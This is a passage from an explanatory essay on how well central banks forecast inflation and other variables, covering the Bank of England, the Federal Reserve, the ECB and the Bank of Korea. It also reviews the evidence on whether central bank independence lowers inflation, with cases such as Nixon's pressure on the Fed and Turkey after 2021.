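The labour market results are worse. For unemployment in the current quarter, the autoregressive model's typical error was about a third of the Bank's. The Bank blames part of this on the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers during the pandemic. Its forecasts assumed the scheme would close on schedule, but the government kept changing the date. The errors were fairly large at other times too. In 2015–19 the Bank persistently overestimated unemployment, by an average of 0.4 percentage points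 one year ahead and 1 point three years ahead. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office had already reported the same bias in 2015, so its continuation is hard to put down to bad luck.

Before the pandemic, wage forecasts were 0.5 to 0.9 points too high at horizons of one to three years, but in 2022–25 they were about 3 points too low. The Bank also ran eight efficiency tests on each variable, some of them similar to the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. At the usual 5% threshold, the unemployment forecasts failed seven of the eight tests, GDP growth failed at least five, wage growth failed three and inflation failed one.

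Even the inflation forecasts were far too low in 2022–25. Their bias two years ahead was 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 points in 2015–19. Bias accounts for about 60% of the mean squared error in the later period, calculated by dividing the squared bias by the squared RMSE, as in the invented example. The autoregressive model's bias in those years was also 3.9 points.

### What other researchers make of the same forecasts

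The Bank's staff were assessing the Bank's own forecasts, but *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and software that the Bank has published so that others can repeat the tests. Separate studies of the inflation forecasts mostly agree with the Bank's assessment, but they also show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmark.

Kanngiesser and Willems, who work at the Bank, call its inflation forecasts since 2011 unbiased, which seems to contradict a bias of several points. They judge bias by the median error, which a few very large misses barely change. The mean error in their data is well away from zero. The median describes an ordinary quarter, but people who lived through the inflation surge might object to a measure that gives it so little weight.

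By the same kind of measure, the Bank's inflation forecasts were more accurate at every horizon the two economists compared than those of an autoregressive model or a "random walk", which assumes that inflation stays at its latest value. The Bank again did worse on the other variables. At three years, the autoregressive model's typical miss was 24% smaller than the Bank's for real wage growth and 21% smaller for GDP growth.

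Kanngiesser and Willems also tested whether the Bank's wage forecasts predicted its inflation errors, which would mean that it was misjudging how wages affect prices. They found that when the Bank had forecast strong real wage growth, inflation two and three years later tended to exceed its forecast, which suggests that it underestimated the effect. It also seemed to underestimate how much low unemployment raises inflation. These findings are fragile, because over the full period since 1997 the wage result disappears and the unemployment result reverses.

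Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a study from outside the Bank at the University of York, tested whether the Bank's inflation forecasts had reliably smaller errors than a random walk and an autoregressive model from 2014 to 2023. The Bank did better in almost every comparison, but often not by enough to rule out chance. For 2019–23, the results depended on how errors were weighted. When errors counted in proportion to their size, the Bank significantly beat the random walk at every horizon and the autoregressive model up to a year ahead. The results were less clear with squared errors, because a few huge misses dominate the average.

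Coroneo also compared the Bank with about 30 professional forecasters surveyed by the Treasury and found no significant difference in accuracy, except that the Bank's year-ahead forecasts were significantly better if overpredictions count as worse than underpredictions. Because of the survey's design, this comparison had only one forecast a year for each horizon, or 20 in all.

### How little data a decade contains

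A central bank that forecasts inflation three years ahead every quarter makes 40 forecasts in a decade, but only about three of them can cover entirely separate periods. Forecasts made in February and May, for example, cover almost the same three years, so a war that breaks out the following year will spoil both, along with most of the forecasts made around the same time.

Suppose forecast errors typically differ from their average by 1 percentage point. With 40 independent errors, an average miss of about a third of a point would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are unbiased. With only three, the average miss would have to be about 2.5 points, which is more than a 2% inflation target.

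A count of three is somewhat too pessimistic, because partly overlapping periods still add some information. Coroneo found that the Bank's three-year-ahead errors were very similar from one quarter to the next but much less so after a year. She also used stricter thresholds than usual to allow for small samples. Still, the recent evidence is very thin. For forecasts made since August 2021, the Bank had 13 one-year-ahead errors to study and only five three-year-ahead errors. The forecasts behind those five errors were all made within a single year, so they amount to little more than one observation of how the Bank coped with one upheaval.

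Chudik and Martínez García compare nearly 40 years of one-year-ahead American forecasts, which gives almost 40 separate periods. The finding that the Federal Reserve's staff have no lasting lead over private forecasters therefore deserves more confidence than any ranking of forecasters based on the past decade in Britain.

### When everyone misses together

A central bank whose forecasts are as accurate as its rivals' has a good defence against the charge of incompetence. In 2021 the Bank of England could not have avoided its large errors by using the consensus forecast or a standard model. The rivals' errors grew along with the Bank's, so most of the deterioration must have come from something that affected them all.

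Federal Reserve officials have a similar record, though this is disputed. Steil argues in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse* that their inflation projections are systematically less accurate than private forecasts. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) finds otherwise for projections made since late 2011. Before the pandemic, the officials' one-year-ahead projections missed by an average of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. From 2020 to 2023, the average misses were 1.39 points for the officials and 1.54 for the survey. The officials publish about a month after the survey, which could explain why they were slightly more accurate.

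Central banks and rival forecasters also tend to be accurate at the same time. *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) reports that European Central Bank (ECB) staff projections for inflation in 2025 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the outcome, and that other institutions' forecasts were nearly as close. Then war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices, and in June the ECB expected the forecast it had made a year earlier for inflation in the second quarter of 2026 to be off by 1.5 points. Energy makes up less than 10% of what euro area households buy, yet surprises in energy prices caused about 60% of the short-term inflation errors in 2025 and 70% in early 2026. Accurate forecasts in a given year may therefore mostly reflect stable oil and gas prices.

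But an error that forecasters share may still have been avoidable. Professional forecasters read the same data and learned from similar textbooks. Coroneo points out that the Bank of England and the forecasters in the Treasury's survey may also have relied on the same market expectations of interest rates. If they all held the same wrong belief about how wages respond to prices, comparing their forecasts with one another would not reveal it.

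American households provide a partial check, because they do not think like economists. The Chicago Fed compared the inflation expectations of households in the University of Michigan's survey with those of professional forecasters. Before the pandemic, households missed by 1.22 percentage points on average and professionals by 0.70. For forecasts made between April 2020 and December 2023, households missed by 2.18 points and professionals by 2.57. Households had always tended to overestimate inflation, which could have made them more accurate by accident, but they were still more accurate after the researchers corrected for this bias. Their expectations began to rise as soon as the pandemic hit, while the professionals' fell.

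This is one episode, and professional forecasters were again more accurate than households by the middle of 2023, so it is a poor reason to let households set interest rates. But it is evidence against the idea that nobody could have expected higher inflation, and the professionals could have looked at the household surveys at the time.

These comparisons also weaken the argument that central banks deserve power because they know more. At the horizons that matter for interest rates, private forecasters know about as much, and a finance minister can buy their forecasts for a small fee. None of these studies compares central bank forecasts with those of the politicians who would otherwise set rates. If officials insulated from politics do make better decisions, the reason may be their willingness to act on forecasts more than their ability to make them.

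## Why a rate-setter's own forecasts are hard to score

A central bank can do its job perfectly and still seem to have no skill at forecasting, because its forecasts lead to decisions that change the outcome. If it foresees high inflation, it can raise interest rates, and if the higher rates work, the inflation never arrives. Economists call this feedback. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because predicting rain does not change the chance of rain.

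### Two banks with identical forecasts

Suppose two countries have a 2% inflation target and face the same pressures on inflation. In the first year, inflation is heading for 5%. The active bank in one country foresees this, sets its policy rate to offset the whole rise, and forecasts 2%. It does the same every year. The idle bank in the other country forecasts 2% out of habit and never changes its rate. Each year, an unforeseeable shock also moves inflation by half a point.

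| Year | Foreseeable pressure (points) | Surprise (points) | Both banks' forecast (%) | Inflation, active bank (%) | Inflation, idle bank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −3 | +0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Both banks have an average error of zero, so neither looks biased. Each bank's forecast never changes, so it explains none of the movement in inflation. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test cannot be run, because it regresses outcomes on forecasts and needs the forecasts to vary. Only the size of the errors distinguishes the banks, with an RMSE of 0.5 points for the active bank and 2.3 for the idle one.

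Even that comparison is fair only because the two countries faced the same pressures. In a calm decade, the idle bank's misses would have been small too. A benchmark that always predicts 2% would score as well as the active bank's forecasts.

The finding that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts two years ahead were no better than those of a simple model may understate the Bank's skill, because policy could have removed some of the movements that a skilled forecaster would have predicted. Policy clearly did not remove many of them after 2021, when the forecast errors were so large.

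### How closely real forecasts follow the target

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England's first Monetary Policy Committee in 1997. He soon decided that his job was to set interest rates so that inflation could be expected to return to target in about two years. A committee that works this way will nearly always publish a two-year inflation forecast close to its target. Goodhart and Pradhan (2023), in *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting*, checked whether the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve published such forecasts.

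The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve have mostly forecast inflation close to 2%. The Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged 2.01% from 1997 to the 2008 financial crisis and 2.00% from 2011 to 2019. The Federal Reserve's forecasts became tightly bunched near 2% in the 2010s, and even more so during the pandemic. In February 2026, RTÉ reported that the Bank of England still expected inflation to stay around 2% until the end of its three-year forecast, after a dip to 1.7%.

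The forecasts hardly varied, so Goodhart and Pradhan could not use the ordinary tests and instead proposed three rules of thumb. A miss of more than 2 percentage points casts doubt on the forecasters' skill. A miss of more than 1 percentage point should start to shrink within two or three quarters. A line fitted through forecasts and outcomes, with no constant term, should have a slope of 1. When every forecast is close to 2%, that slope is roughly average inflation divided by the average forecast, so the slope rule is mainly a test of bias.

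On the slope rule, the Bank of England did well before the financial crisis, with 1.04. The European Central Bank (ECB) scored 1.30, because it kept forecasting that inflation would fall to about 1.7% while inflation stayed slightly above 2%. From 2011 to 2019 the ECB's slope was 0.79, because inflation stayed low instead of recovering as forecast. Its slope for the whole period to 2019 was 1.08, which looks respectable only because its errors largely cancelled out.

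Goodhart and Pradhan concluded that central banks overestimated their power to return inflation to target in ordinary times, but in crises underestimated how strongly stimulus and recovery would push inflation up. In early 2009, the Bank of England forecast inflation of 0.5% for early 2011, and it was 3.6%. Goodhart and Pradhan suspect that in ordinary years forecasters relied too much on the public expecting inflation to return to target, when households and firms pay more attention to recent prices. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the banks' internal data.

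### Errors that come from the assumed interest rate

The Bank of England's and the European Central Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. Such a forecast can turn out wrong because the bank sets different rates.

Suppose markets expect a policy rate of 3%, but the committee plans to raise it to 5%. The bank bases its forecast on the rate markets expect. At that rate, inflation in two years would be 3%, so the bank publishes a forecast of 3%. The committee then raises the rate to 5%. If each extra point lowers inflation by half a point, inflation comes out at 2%. The forecast error is minus 1 point, even though the bank understood the economy and its own plans perfectly.

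A forecast like this can be useful because it differs from the inflation target. Investors can infer from the 3% that the interest rates they expect are too low. In late 2022 the Bank of England's central forecast for inflation at the end of 2024 was 1.4%, which suggested that markets expected higher rates than the target required. But the Bank also thought inflation was more likely to exceed that forecast than to fall short of it, and allowing for this raised its average forecast to 1.9%, so this signal was weak.

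Coroneo compares this method with two others. A bank can assume that its rate won't change, but this is least realistic during upheaval, when good forecasts matter most. Or its staff can forecast the policy rate along with everything else, as in Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand. Coroneo considers the likely path of policy the best basis for accurate forecasts. Many central banks avoid publishing a rate path because people may treat it as a promise, and there is some evidence that announced paths influence later decisions.

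Markets have been poor at predicting the Bank of England's rate decisions. In 2010 and 2011 they expected rate rises that did not happen, and in recent years they have repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank went on to set. Rates higher than the Bank's forecasts assumed should have left inflation below those forecasts, but it came out far above, so the markets' recent error does not explain the Bank's. If the staff had known the true path of Bank Rate and nothing else, they would have forecast even lower inflation and missed by more.

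Forecasts also rest on assumed energy prices, and correcting for these makes the Bank of England's record look better. The largest miss in its August 2021 forecast was 8.2 points, and about half of that disappeared when Bank staff reran the forecast with the energy prices that actually followed. Such reruns are the natural way to separate a bad assumption from bad forecasting, but the result depends on the model, and the staff used one they had since improved. Choosing the assumption is also part of the forecaster's job, and Abiry and colleagues list badly chosen assumptions among the faults an evaluation should look for.

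### How an honest forecast can lean toward the target

*Forecasting with Feedback* found long spells of bias in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. It also fitted the Mincer–Zarnowitz line to those forecasts over successive ten-year periods. The slope was around 1, as it should be, from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again in the late 1990s. By the mid-2000s it was clearly negative, meaning that higher forecasts tended to precede lower inflation. In the last years before the pandemic it was indistinguishable from zero.

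Economists usually read such results as a sign that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than the other. *Forecasting with Feedback* shows mathematically that the same results arise without either, if the staff want to minimise their squared errors and are unsure how strongly the committee will react.

Suppose inflation is heading for 5% and the target is 2%. The staff think the committee is equally likely to offset 10% or 90% of the 3-point gap. Leaving random shocks aside, inflation will be either 4.7% or 2.3%, for an average of 3.5%. But in the model, the staff's best forecast is 2.9%.

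The reason is that the committee acts on what it reads. It knows its staff's habits and correctly takes 2.9% to mean that inflation is heading for 5%. If the staff wrote 3.5% instead, the committee would conclude that inflation was heading for 7% and would react to a 5-point gap. Inflation would then come out at 4.5% or 0.5%, and the staff's mean squared error would rise from 1.8 to 5. So they write 2.9% and are too low by 0.6 points on average, although nobody is trying to mislead anyone. (A member of the public who took the 2.9% at face value would still be misled.)

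When inflation is heading below target, the same reasoning makes the forecast too high, so the direction of the bias changes with the state of the economy, as it did in the Federal Reserve's record. If the committee offsets the whole gap on average, inflation averages 2% whatever the forecast was, and a regression of inflation on the forecast has a slope of zero. The bias disappears if the staff can predict the committee's reaction exactly.

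The match with the data is suggestive, but the paper does not estimate how much of the pattern this mechanism explains, and it acknowledges that other causes may contribute. Its model also assumes that the staff anticipate the committee's reaction. In practice, the Federal Reserve's staff start from an assumed path of interest rates and then adjust the forecast by judgement, so the model fits only to the extent that those adjustments reflect what the staff think the committee will do.

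### The Bank of Korea's forecasts

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, tested directly for this kind of bias. They collected the bank's forecasts by hand from press releases and reports and compared them with half-yearly inflation from 1999 to 2024. They then split the forecasts by whether inflation was above the target when the bank made them.

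Across all the forecasts, the average error was not significantly different from zero at any horizon, at the usual 5% threshold. But the forecasts made one and three quarters ahead were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above, and these errors cancelled out in the overall average. At two quarters, the evidence of bias was weaker and appeared only when inflation was below target. At four quarters, the average errors showed no bias in either case.

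The samples are small. The test of forecasts three quarters ahead uses 25 forecasts, 10 of them from times when inflation was above target. The errors also come in long runs, such as the overestimates of 2013–16 and the underestimates of 2021–22, so there are fewer independent episodes than forecasts. The uneven results across horizons may be partly due to the bank publishing fewer forecasts before 2012.

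Feedback can't easily explain the lean in forecasts one quarter ahead, because a change in interest rates barely affects inflation that soon. It seems more likely that the bank's economists underestimated how long inflation would stay away from target. Seong and Lee also consistently reduced the typical miss by adjusting each new forecast for the pattern in past errors. They used only the bank's own forecasts and published inflation figures, so the bank could have made the same correction.

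Seong and Lee cite research by Granziera and colleagues that found the same pattern at the European Central Bank as in Korea, with forecasts too high when inflation was below about 1.8% and too low when it was above.

### Whether the Federal Reserve's projections are empty

In August 2026 Steil and Yuma Schuster took the criticism further by plotting the median inflation projections of Federal Reserve officials for two and three years ahead. The projections were nearly always almost exactly 2%. Steil and Schuster concluded that these numbers are closer to a "declaration" of where officials want inflation to go than to an estimate of where it will be. In their view, the public learns at most that officials are still committed to the target, and the projections may hide how uncertain inflation is and what officials would do if lowering it threatened jobs.

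The June 2026 projections fit this description. Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* shows that the median inflation projection for 2028 stayed at 2.0% even though the median for 2026 had jumped since March. But FRED's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate* (2026) puts the midpoint between the highest and lowest projections for 2028 at 2.15%, so at least one official expected inflation above target.

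Officials can reply that they were asked to assume whatever policy they each consider appropriate. An official who thinks that policy would bring inflation back to 2% within two years should project 2%. Projecting 3% would mean she expects inflation to stay well above target even under the policy she considers best.

On this view, the useful information is in the interest rate path that each official submits alongside the inflation projection. Two officials may both project 2% inflation for 2028 while one thinks this requires a policy rate of 3% and the other 5%, which is a real disagreement about the economy. This defence depends on officials publishing their rate paths, and Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that Warsh declined to submit one in June 2026.

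The reply works better for the individual projections than for the median. Each official assumes the policy he or she would choose, but the committee adopts only one policy. According to FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025), the projections are neither a committee plan nor a decision about future policy. The median therefore does not predict the result of any particular policy, and scoring it as if it did is a mistake.

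Officials also cannot keep saying indefinitely that policy will bring inflation back to 2%. Inflation has been above target long enough for several rounds of two-year projections to come due. New shocks may explain some of the misses, but if inflation keeps failing to return to target as officials expect, they should at some point lower their estimate of what their policies can achieve.

### Telling confidence from wishful thinking and signalling

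Officials who publish a 2% inflation forecast might have good grounds to think that policy will achieve it. They might believe it without good grounds, or they might not believe it and publish it to keep the public's expectations low. The published number is the same in each case, so other evidence is needed to tell which is true.

If officials deliberately used their forecasts to send signals, what they published would differ from what they privately expected. Goodhart and Pradhan reject the idea that forecasters knowingly misled the public, because hundreds of experts in several countries would have had to keep the secret for decades. Goodhart also saw no such deception when he was at the Bank. These points are persuasive against a hidden second set of forecasts, but less so against a milder habit of each official rounding an honest 2.3% down to 2%, which requires no conspiracy.

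The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts are better evidence because they stay secret for five years, which makes them of little use for reassuring the public. In the 2010s they also clustered near 2%, so signalling is unlikely to be the main reason that forecasts in those years were so close to target. The period since 2021 can't be tested this way until the archives are released. The Bank of England, for example, will not release its 2021 transcripts until 2029.

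Wishful thinking should produce errors that the forecasters could have predicted from their own record, as in Korea. Feedback can also produce predictable errors, so it helps to check whether the bias disappears at horizons too short for policy to matter, and whether it shrinks when the committee becomes easier to predict. If it does neither, wishful thinking or a faulty model is the more likely explanation.

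Officials who sometimes forecast that they will miss their inflation target give people more reason to believe them when they forecast 2%. The Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged 1.18% during the financial crisis, and the European Central Bank's rose above 3% at the end of 2022. The Bank of England's crisis forecasts were among its least accurate, but they show that its committee was willing to say that policy might not reach the target in time.

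Central banks can also publish a range around the forecast, which outsiders can score even if the central number never moves. If inflation falls outside a 90% range far more than one time in ten, the bank was overconfident. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, cited by Seong and Lee, studied four central banks, including the Bank of England, and found that their ranges were too wide at short horizons and too narrow at long ones. This counts against the central banks, because confidence in policy matters most at long horizons.

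The most direct remedy would be for the bank to publish two forecasts, one for leaving its rate unchanged and one for changing it. In the invented example, the active bank would have published 5% and 2% for the first year, while the idle bank would have had only its 2% to publish. Nobody could check the 5% against an outcome, because the active bank changed its rate, but outside economists could compare it with their own estimates at the time. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) is a step in this direction, since it includes alternative scenarios and simulations of different policies alongside its central projection.

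## Whether independent central banks have delivered lower inflation

Inflation results are easier to judge than forecasts, because nobody has to work out what the central bank assumed. If the theory of inflation bias is right, countries that protect their central banks from politicians should have lower inflation on average. Economists have made this comparison for more than thirty years, and their results depend heavily on how they measure independence and which countries and years they include.

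### Putting a number on independence

The most common way to measure a central bank's independence is to score the law that governs it. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) asked sixteen questions about each bank's statute, covering the governor's appointment and dismissal, who decides monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, updated a longer index that also scores the bank's finances and its duty to report. The index covers 155 countries and runs from 0 to 1. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) report in *Long run inflation* that the average score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in 2018–2023.

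Central banks can have more or less freedom in practice than they have by law. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* discusses the "Japan problem": until the 1990s, the Bank of Japan was by statute one of the least independent central banks in the world, yet it kept prices stable and had far more freedom in practice than its legal independence score implied.

Legal scores of central bank independence also reflect both insulation from politics and openness. Dincer, Eichengreen and Martinez (2024), in *Central Bank Independence*, collected almost every central bank statute since 1800 and found that independence rose after 1980 and, to a lesser extent, in the 1920s. Using machine learning, they found that disclosure and reporting duties were the topics in current statutes most strongly associated with high scores. If banks with high scores have lower inflation, these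 duties may be part of the reason.

Another measure counts how often a country changes its central bank governor, since frequent changes may mean that politicians are dismissing governors. But a governor who always obeys the president can stay for decades, and many governors leave for ordinary reasons. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) cites a study by Vuletin and Zhu, which found that early removals and replacements with government allies raised inflation, while routine changes at the end of a term did not.

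Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, read country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and recorded whether each bank was reportedly resisting political pressure or giving in to it. About 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year, including many with strong legal protection, and pressure was associated with higher inflation. In a summary of the work, Binder adds that 39% of the banks had faced pressure at least once since 2010, and that more than 90% of the pressure was for easier policy. This measure misses private pressure, such as phone calls, and banks so compliant that nobody needs to press them. Analysts may also write more about politics when inflation is already high.

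### The comparison that made the case

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest for independence, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which scored lowest. Textbooks such as Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, which gives the period as 1955–1988, still print the paper's chart of these results.

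Alesina and Summers also found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This suggested that countries could have low inflation without harming the rest of the economy, a better result than Rogoff's theory predicted, since his conservative banker does less to protect output from shocks. But the result was also disappointing for supporters of independence, because if the public believes an independent bank's promises, lowering inflation should put fewer people out of work. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, cited several studies in which the rise in unemployment needed to lower inflation was no smaller where banks were more independent, and appeared to be larger.

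The chart has only sixteen points, and some of the years they cover are weak evidence about independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* criticises the early studies for mixing periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Until the early 1970s most of these countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, which left their central banks little room to choose a different inflation rate, however independent they were by law.

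Later work asked which kind of independence mattered. Hendrickson points out that Debelle and Fischer found a link with low inflation only for instrument independence, and weak evidence that inflation was lower where the government set the goal. Using more recent data, Balls, Howat and Stansbury similarly found that inflation was lower where central banks controlled their operations, but that keeping politicians out of goals and appointments made no detectable difference. Both findings fit Walsh's argument that politicians should set the goal and leave the interest rate to the bank.

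Balls and his co-authors began by observing that the link between independence and lower inflation in the famous chart was clear in the 1980s, but that by the early 2000s many rich countries had similarly low inflation despite very different independence scores. Either independence had stopped mattering, or nearly all of these countries by then had the part of it that matters.

### Whether independence is a cause or a symptom

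Posen argued that laws cannot protect a central bank that nobody powerful wants to defend. In his account, a country gets both an independent central bank and low inflation when its financial industry dislikes inflation and has the political influence to act on that. He scored the industry's influence using four features:

- whether banks can also deal in securities, which gives financial firms a common interest;
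- whether some other body supervises them, so that they have no quarrel with the central bank;
- whether the legislature has few parties;
- whether the country is a federation.

He tested the idea on 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, then added 15 developing countries with low or moderate inflation. The score predicted both independence and average inflation. Once he took the score into account, independence no longer predicted inflation.

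Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, extended the comparison to 62 countries between 1973 and 1994. After controlling for each country's trade, political stability, past inflation, and need for revenue from printing money, they found that central bank independence explained almost none of the differences in inflation. The financial sector's opposition to inflation also explained little, so their results support Posen's general objection but weaken his particular explanation.

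Their control for past inflation may hide part of the effect of independence. If the Bundesbank's independence kept German inflation low in the 1960s, and low inflation in the 1960s helps to predict low inflation in the 1980s, then the control removes some of that effect. Their sample also included countries such as Brazil, where inflation averaged 127%, which makes a difference of a few points between Britain and Germany hard to see.

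Garriga, in *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset*, warns that the association between central bank independence and inflation is very sensitive to which countries a study includes. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but higher inflation in poorer ones. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, found that independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013.

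Klomp and De Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies in a meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals had favoured statistically significant results. After correcting for this bias, they still found that independence lowered inflation, so the finding is unlikely to be only a product of selective publishing. However, most of the studies compared countries that differ in many ways besides central bank independence, and pooling the studies cannot remove that flaw.

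### Countries that would have improved anyway

Comparing each country with its own past avoids many of those differences, but it can make a policy look effective when inflation would have fallen anyway. Suppose inflation everywhere is drifting towards 3%. One country starts at 10%, adopts an inflation target in response and ends the decade at 3%. Another starts at 4%, changes nothing and also ends at 3%. Inflation fell by 7 points in the first country and 1 point in the second, so anyone who simply compared the two falls would attribute the 6-point difference to the target, even though it had no effect.

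Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries that adopted targets, but it had also started higher there. Among countries that started from similar levels, those with targets did no better. The comparison tends to understate the effect of targets, because some countries without a formal one, such as the United States, behaved much as if they had one.

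Their study was about inflation targets, but the objection also applies to independence. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque note in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* that governments have often strengthened their central banks after high inflation, when inflation was likely to fall somewhat anyway.

Two recent studies use Romelli's index to follow 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Athanasopoulos and colleagues estimate that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 in a developing one. These effects are much larger than the immediate ones because inflation persists from year to year. If 80% of each year's inflation carries over to the next, a law that immediately lowers inflation by 1 point will lower it by 1.8 points in the second year and eventually by 5. If 90%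 carries over, the eventual effect is 10 points. A small error in measuring persistence can therefore change the estimated eventual effect a lot, although the researchers found similar effects with a method that measures later inflation directly.

To deal with the timing of reforms, Jung and colleagues used only the part of the reforms that neighbouring countries seem to have prompted. A government whose neighbours have given their central banks more independence is more likely to do the same, for reasons that may have little to do with its own inflation. The method works only if neighbours' laws affect a country's inflation solely through its own law, which is doubtful in a region where governments were all trying to lower inflation together.

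They measured how far inflation was from target and excess money growth, which is how much faster the money supply grows than the economy and is a cause of inflation. Large reforms reduced excess money growth by about 2 to 3 percentage points after ten years, and reversals increased it. But the benefits came mainly from reforms before 2000. They were not significant in autocracies or countries with fixed exchange rates, and were weak or absent in countries with an inflation target.

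The public rarely hears about those limits. In January 2026, Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* described an ECB blog post, also about 155 central banks over half a century, as showing that independent banks are consistently better at controlling inflation. Another ECB working paper, Stracca's *The Great Moderation at 40*, compared 37 advanced economies during the calm decades before the pandemic. It found lower inflation where a country's institutions were better in general, but no significant effect from central bank independence or inflation targeting. Competent governments may be more likely both to keep inflation low and to leave their central banks alone.

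### Sudden changes in independence

A sudden change in one country is closer to an experiment than a comparison of averages is. On 6 May 1997, five days after winning an election, Britain's new government surprised investors by announcing that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Britain sells some bonds with fixed payments and others with payments that rise with inflation. The gap between their yields roughly measures the inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for the risk that they are wrong. The gap on long-term bonds fell by about half a percentage point after the announcement.

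Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, found that ordinary economic news moved this gap for distant years before independence but not afterwards. Investors had apparently stopped treating each surprise as a clue to inflation a decade away. Independence seems to have persuaded them that low inflation would last, but British inflation had already fallen from more than 7% in 1991 to less than 3% in 1996, while the finance minister still set interest rates.

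Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used U.S. presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to find more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton 6. A president may call the Federal Reserve's chairman just to ask about a recession, so Drechsel could not treat every contact as pressure. He used a statistical model to find times when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose together. He also assumed that pressure was the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon wanted easier money before the 1972 election and pressed the chairman, Arthur Burns, for it.

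Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered the interest rate by 1 percentage point immediately and eventually raised prices by about 4%. Nixon and Burns met 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Drechsel calculates that half that pressure, or 17 extra meetings over six months, would leave prices about 7% higher after a decade, adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to inflation. The pressure did not raise output or reduce unemployment.

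Drechsel assumes in the model that pressure pushes prices up, so the model does not test whether this happens. Its findings are the size and persistence of the rise and the lack of a boost to output. These depend heavily on one episode, which occurred in the same months that Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold. Drechsel checked this by estimating the effect of a general inflationary shock in 1971, which faded much sooner. He also got similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s. His estimate has changed slightly with the method. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the price rise at more than 8%.

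Bolhuis and colleagues looked for political interference in 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. After a politically motivated change, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Growth also rose for a time, unlike in Drechsel's results, so politicians may sometimes get the short boom they want. When the new governor held unorthodox views, forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years, but there was no such rise after orthodox appointments. Countries with more frequent political appointments had long-term expectations further above target, but scores on the legal index showed no such relationship.

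All three researchers read news reports and used their judgement to classify the doubtful cases, and they would have known how inflation later turned out. Their category of political changes also covers more than pressure for easy money. It includes Argentina's change in 2015, when a new president replaced a governor he considered unqualified. Most advanced economies had no political changes, so the results mostly describe emerging markets.

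Turkey is the most dramatic case. President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed the central bank's governor in March 2021, days after the bank had raised its policy rate to 19%. The bank cut the rate to 14% between September and December, while inflation was rising, and to 8.5% by early 2023. Official inflation peaked at about 85% in October 2022. After the 2023 election, new leadership at the bank raised the rate to 50%, and inflation began a lasting decline in mid-2024. Turkish law guaranteed the bank's autonomy throughout. *Central banks face threats to their independence* (Bodea and Garriga, 2024) lists both Turkey and Argentina as places where inflation was high after politicians curtailed independence.

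The global energy shock explains only a small part of Turkey's inflation, because average inflation in other countries peaked at around 9%. But Turkey's president was acting on a theory that most economists reject. A finance minister who preferred slightly lower rates would probably do much less harm, so Turkey is a poor guide to what British or American politicians would do with the same power.

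### The surge of 2021–2023

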